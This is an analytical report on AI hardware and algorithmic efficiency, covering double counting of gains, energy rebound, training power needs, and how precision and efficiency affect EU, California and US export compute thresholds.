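8-bit training is the simplest example of how the same gain can be counted twice. Suppose a developer switches a run from 16 bits to 8 and needs half the chip-hours. Someone tracking hardware by each chip's 8-bit speed records a 2x gain, and someone tracking algorithms by the chip-hours needed to reach the same quality also records 2x. Multiplying the two gives 4x, but the actual gain is 2x. Measuring algorithmic progress in FLOP avoids the error, because the run still performs the same number of operations.

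Counting in FLOP doesn't prevent double counting for mixture-of-experts models, because they need fewer operations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does 4.4 times less arithmetic per token than a dense 70-billion-parameter model. If a chip maker compared a new rack running DeepSeek with an old rack running the dense model, the apparent gain in tokens per joule would include the savings from the model, and multiplying that gain by algorithmic progress would count those savings twice. Running the same model on both racks, as Nvidia did for Rubin, prevents this.

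Pilz and colleagues faced a related problem with their supercomputer data. If they had used each system's fastest number format, machines from the early 2020s with 8-bit circuits would have looked more powerful than they were, since few developers trained in 8 bits then. Extrapolating that trend would also have assumed that formats keep getting narrower. They used 16-bit speed for the main trends and found that it mostly agreed with the fastest-format measure.

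Even a careful division of efficiency gains between models and hardware depends on the measure. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 models small enough for local use on eight accelerators, using about a million real chat and reasoning queries. They compared the best local pairing of model and accelerator from 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia workstation GPU) with the best from 2025 (GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max).

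| Measure | Total gain | Model part | Hardware part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per watt | 5.3x | 3.1x | 1.7x |
| Accuracy per joule | 18x | 3.1x | 5.9x |

Power is energy per second, so accuracy per watt gives no credit for finishing sooner. Newer hardware draws less power and also answers faster, and only the per-joule measure counts both. By the first measure models contributed most of the progress, and by the second hardware did. (The periods may also differ, since one caption gives the 18x as a gain over 16 months.)

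The "model" and "hardware" labels also don't fully separate the two kinds of gain. The 3.1x credited to models is entirely the rise in the share of queries answered correctly, from 23.2% to 71.3%. The 1.7x credited to hardware matches the fall in average power, from about 293 watts to 171. But a model that does less arithmetic per token can also lower power and answer time, and with this method that saving would be counted as a hardware gain. A forecaster who took the 5.9x as hardware progress and then added a separate gain for mixture-of-experts models could count part of it twice.

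### What happens if the one-time gains end

EPRI uses a simple rule for the power that training needs:

**power growth = compute growth ÷ (growth in run length × efficiency growth)**

Recent trends give 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3x a year. Runs can't keep getting longer at their recent pace. Many already last around 100 days, and a run of more than about 15 months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and algorithms. EPRI therefore expects run length to grow only 10% to 20% a year. The table uses 15%, and its last two columns assume that power keeps growing at the historical 2.2x.

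| Efficiency growth per year | Power growth needed for 4.2x compute | Compute growth with 2.2x power | Years to 100x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52x (EPRI, upper) | 2.4x | 3.8x | 3.4 |
| 1.46x (high case) | 2.5x | 3.7x | 3.5 |
| 1.33x (EPRI, lower) | 2.7x | 3.4x | 3.8 |
| 1.30x (middle case) | 2.8x | 3.3x | 3.9 |
| 1.13x (low case) | 3.2x | 2.9x | 4.4 |
| 1.00x (no gains) | 3.7x | 2.5x | 5.0 |

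If a timeline forecast assumes that an ability requires 100 times today's training compute, using the low case instead of EPRI's lower rate delays the ability by about seven months. The delay is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute the ability needs. Keeping compute growth at 4.2x in the low case would take about twice as much power after four years as at EPRI's lower rate.

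Slower progress would also require more spending. If performance per dollar rose 1.2x a year instead of 1.49x, keeping training compute on its 5x-a-year trend would cost 2.4 times as much after four years. Budgets are already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

Buying more chips is the other way to compensate. The speed of leading supercomputers grew 2.5x a year because each year owners installed 1.6x as many chips and each chip was 1.6x as fast. If chips became only 1.3x as fast each year, owners would need 1.9x as many to keep that pace. Dean expects chip production to grow 1.65x a year through 2027, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and then only about 1.25x a year as factories run short of wafer capacity. A slowdown in efficiency gains after 2027 would therefore coincide with slower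 growth in chip production.

### Whether efficiency lowers energy use

Better efficiency cuts the energy for each task, but cheaper tasks can lead people to run more of them, an effect economists call rebound. If efficiency lowers the cost of use in proportion, then:

**change in energy use = (efficiency gain)^(e − 1)**

Here *e* is the percentage by which use rises when cost falls by 1%. In the middle case for decode, a 5.1x gain, total energy falls by 56% if *e* is 0.5 and rises to 2.3 times its original level if *e* is 1.5. Electricity is only part of the cost of a token, so use would rise less in response to energy savings alone.

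S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy used by a Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year, and argues that efficiency enables much more consumption instead of reducing it. EPRI notes that after DeepSeek, a developer known for training models cheaply, released R1, every big US cloud company announced large increases in AI investment. Both examples are consistent with a strong rebound but don't prove one. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that AI energy use would grow about 1.6x a year, and it might have grown faster without better chips. None of these sources estimates *e*.

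EPRI gives a reason to doubt that a breakthrough in chips would make training compute grow much faster. Training compute has grown by about 4x a year through many changes in the industry, and developers need time to prepare more data and run trial experiments before each larger run. If growth doesn't speed up much, better chips would save some power.

The effect of efficiency gains is clearer where power is the limit. S&P Global says that Dominion Energy, the utility for Northern Virginia's data centres, has 70 gigawatts of connection requests pending, and that waits in the most active markets exceed six years. An operator with a fixed grid connection and unmet demand for compute will use all of its power however efficient its chips are. Forecasts for such sites should therefore apply the full efficiency gain to compute and none of it to electricity use.

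## Setting and revising legal compute thresholds

Efficiency gains also change which developers and chips the law covers, because several laws use computing thresholds. Training thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model. Chip thresholds in US export rules are based on a chip's speed and determine whether a seller needs a licence to ship it abroad.

### The limits in late 2026

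| Law | Limit | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the Commission, test the model and report incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency duties, strictest for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | The same as California's | Similar duties |
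| US export rules | A speed score, explained below | Licence needed for sales to China and some other countries |

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Their compute threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations later that month, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). New York's act originally applied only to models that cost at least $100 million in compute, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that cost test with California's wording. California counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

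### How the count treats number formats

California's definition refers to "integer or floating-point operations" and doesn't mention precision, so on a plain reading a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025), explicitly tells developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision".

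Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 8 bits, half the EU limit. On paper, the same machines could perform 10²⁵ operations in 4 bits in the same time, reaching the limit with no more chips or electricity. If 15% of the work stays in 16 bits, as in current recipes, the gain over a similar 8-bit run is 1.6x on the older GB200 and 2.0x on the newer GB300. The run would then reach about 8 × 10²⁴ operations on a GB200 and the limit on a GB300.

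If the developer switches to a lower-precision format but trains the same model on the same data, the operation count stays at 5 × 10²⁴ and the run finishes sooner. The count rises only if the developer uses the saved time for a larger run, which should produce a better model. Training runs in 4-bit have come within about 1.5% of the loss of higher-precision runs, so counting operations equally at both precisions tracks capability fairly well.

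Developers can estimate the number of operations used in training from the model's size and training data, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed per chip and the utilization. The hardware method carries the risk of using the wrong speed or utilization.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, points out that the peak speed used in a hardware estimate must match the number format used in training. DeepSeek-V3's run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU limit. If someone used a monitoring tool's 95% "GPU utilization" instead of the delivered share of peak speed, the hardware estimate would be 9.0 × 10²⁴ with the 16-bit peak and 1.8 × 10²⁵ with the 8-bit peak. These errors far exceed the 30% that the guidelines allow. The study recommends requiring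 both estimates, which would expose such mistakes.

Their advice on 1-bit models is less convincing. They recommend counting the operations actually performed, but then cut the usual 6 FLOP per parameter and token to 0.16 because 1-bit arithmetic uses about 38 times less energy. That would count a run of 10²⁶ operations as only 2.7 × 10²⁴, even though the energy saving applies mainly to running a finished model, not to training one. The Commission avoids this loophole by counting all operations equally.

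### How export rules score a chip

US export rules do adjust for precision. Their measure, total processing performance, is:

**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

The B200's advertised speeds are 10 PFLOP/s (10,000 trillion operations a second) in 8 bits and 20 PFLOP/s in 4 bits. Multiplying speed by bit width gives a score of 80,000 in both cases (10,000 × 8 and 20,000 × 4). The rules use dense speeds, which are half the advertised ones, so the B200 scores 40,000.

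| Chip | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | No 4-bit circuits |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The score is speed multiplied by the bit width of the number format, and the highest score across formats counts. Multiplying by bit width cancels the gain from a narrower format only if halving the width doubles the speed, which it does on the GB200 but not on the GB300.

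The score leaves out memory bandwidth, the links between chips and delivered speed, and the Commerce Department has repeatedly had to add other limits. Its first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and had links of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia stayed under the link limit with the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 the department dropped the link test and added a limit on the score per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers couldn't get around the score limit by combining many small, efficient chips.

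Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's score. But its memory bandwidth is 4 TB/s, versus 3.35 TB/s for the H100, so by the roofline rule it can be about 1.2 times as fast at decode when memory is the limit. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of sales to China for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

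None of these rules measures delivered speed. Rubin's dense 8-bit speed gives it a score of at least 140,000, which is 2.3 times the GB300's, but its measured throughput per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.75 times the GB300's.

### What efficiency gains do to a fixed limit

More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper without changing how many a model needs, so more developers can afford a run above the limit. The table shows how much power a site needs to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, starting from a Blackwell site that delivers 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule and applying the three forecast cases. A run at the EU limit needs a tenth as much power.

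| Case | Blackwell site | End of 2030 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23 MW | 14 MW | 7 MW |
| Middle | 23 MW | 8 MW | 1.8 MW |
| High | 23 MW | 5 MW | 0.6 MW |

If 4-bit training made runs 1.6x more energy-efficient and nothing else improved, lawmakers could restore the limit's original reach by raising it 1.6x once. If efficiency keeps improving, the energy needed to reach the limit falls every year. To hold that energy constant, lawmakers would have to raise the limit tenfold every 19 years in the low case, every nine years in the middle case and every six years in the high case.

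Hardware efficiency is therefore a weak reason to revise thresholds often, and growth in spending is a stronger one. Frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year, or tenfold every 17 months, mostly because developers use more chips. Even if efficiency stopped improving, a fixed threshold would cover more models each year. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

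Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the limit instead, because a fixed limit starts to miss models as capable as those it once caught. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the rate EPRI cites, a limit meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to fall 3x a year, while one meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise 5x a year. Starting from the same level, the two limits would be 225 times apart after two years. Forecasts of chip efficiency can't determine which one a law should use.

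### Keeping or raising the number

Erben and colleagues defend compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. The EU can also tolerate an imperfect threshold because a developer above it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a risky model below it. Keeping the threshold unchanged also gives developers legal certainty.

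Critics say the EU's threshold is too low. The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called it "outdated" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). France and Germany want it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, and the AI Act names hardware efficiency as a reason to do so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the year's priorities, but by April the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

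The same dispute has reached the US. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms.

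A revenue test like California's answers much of the objection about small firms without changing the compute threshold, but it could exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The state's legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller developers' models may need further legislation in the future.

### Indexing it

An indexed limit would rise automatically. Erben and colleagues give the example of a limit set ten times below the largest known training run, which would be about 10²⁶ today. Indexing would keep the number of covered models manageable, but developers couldn't be sure which rules would apply to a run they were planning, and leading companies could influence the limit by choosing what to disclose. It would also ignore algorithmic progress.

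They prefer raising the threshold to 10²⁶ immediately, then reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and with compute growing 4x to 5x a year, each review would have to allow for roughly a doubling before the next. Regular reviews suit that aim better than a one-off correction, but depend on a regulator with enough staff and access to reliable data. A regulator mainly worried about a fixed level of ability would have to lower the threshold instead.

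A law can also index its compute threshold by adding a minimum cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, required both 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million. An agency could have reset the number of operations from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If performance per dollar kept rising 1.49x a year, $100 million would buy about seven times as much compute after five years, so the law would still cover only expensive runs. But coverage would depend on market prices and on the developer's own estimate of them. A shortage of chips or memory could raise a model's training cost enough to bring it under the law without making it more capable.

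### Normalizing for precision

Export rules already adjust for the number of bits in each operation, and a training threshold could do the same. The 8-bit run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations and the 4-bit run of 10²⁵ would then both count as 4 × 10²⁵ bit-operations, so a developer wouldn't cross the limit just because lower precision got more operations from the same machines. This would measure hardware use more consistently but would be a worse measure of the model.

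A compute threshold that adjusts for bits counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. By the multipliers in QuEST, however, a 4-bit model performs about as well as a 16-bit model with 70% as many parameters, and the best 4-bit training recipes do better than that. A developer could therefore stay under a bit-adjusted limit with a model that would be well above it if all operations counted equally. Counting operations equally is the better rule for training, at least down to 4 bits, while adjusting for bits makes more sense for chips, where the law is meant to measure the hardware.

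### Replacing it

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. It argues that compute thresholds miss models that gain their abilities with little training compute. For example, a developer can distil a large model into a small one, and the EU's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the large model. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer questions, and thresholds based on training compute don't include this.

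Erben and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, but they argue that the alternatives are worse before release because regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. That is a good reason to keep compute as a first filter and use tests to decide which duties apply, but a weaker reason to rely on compute alone, especially for models distilled from others.

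*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would rely more heavily on testing, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let CAISI require companies to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If CAISI used that power to limit compute, it would have to decide whether a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.
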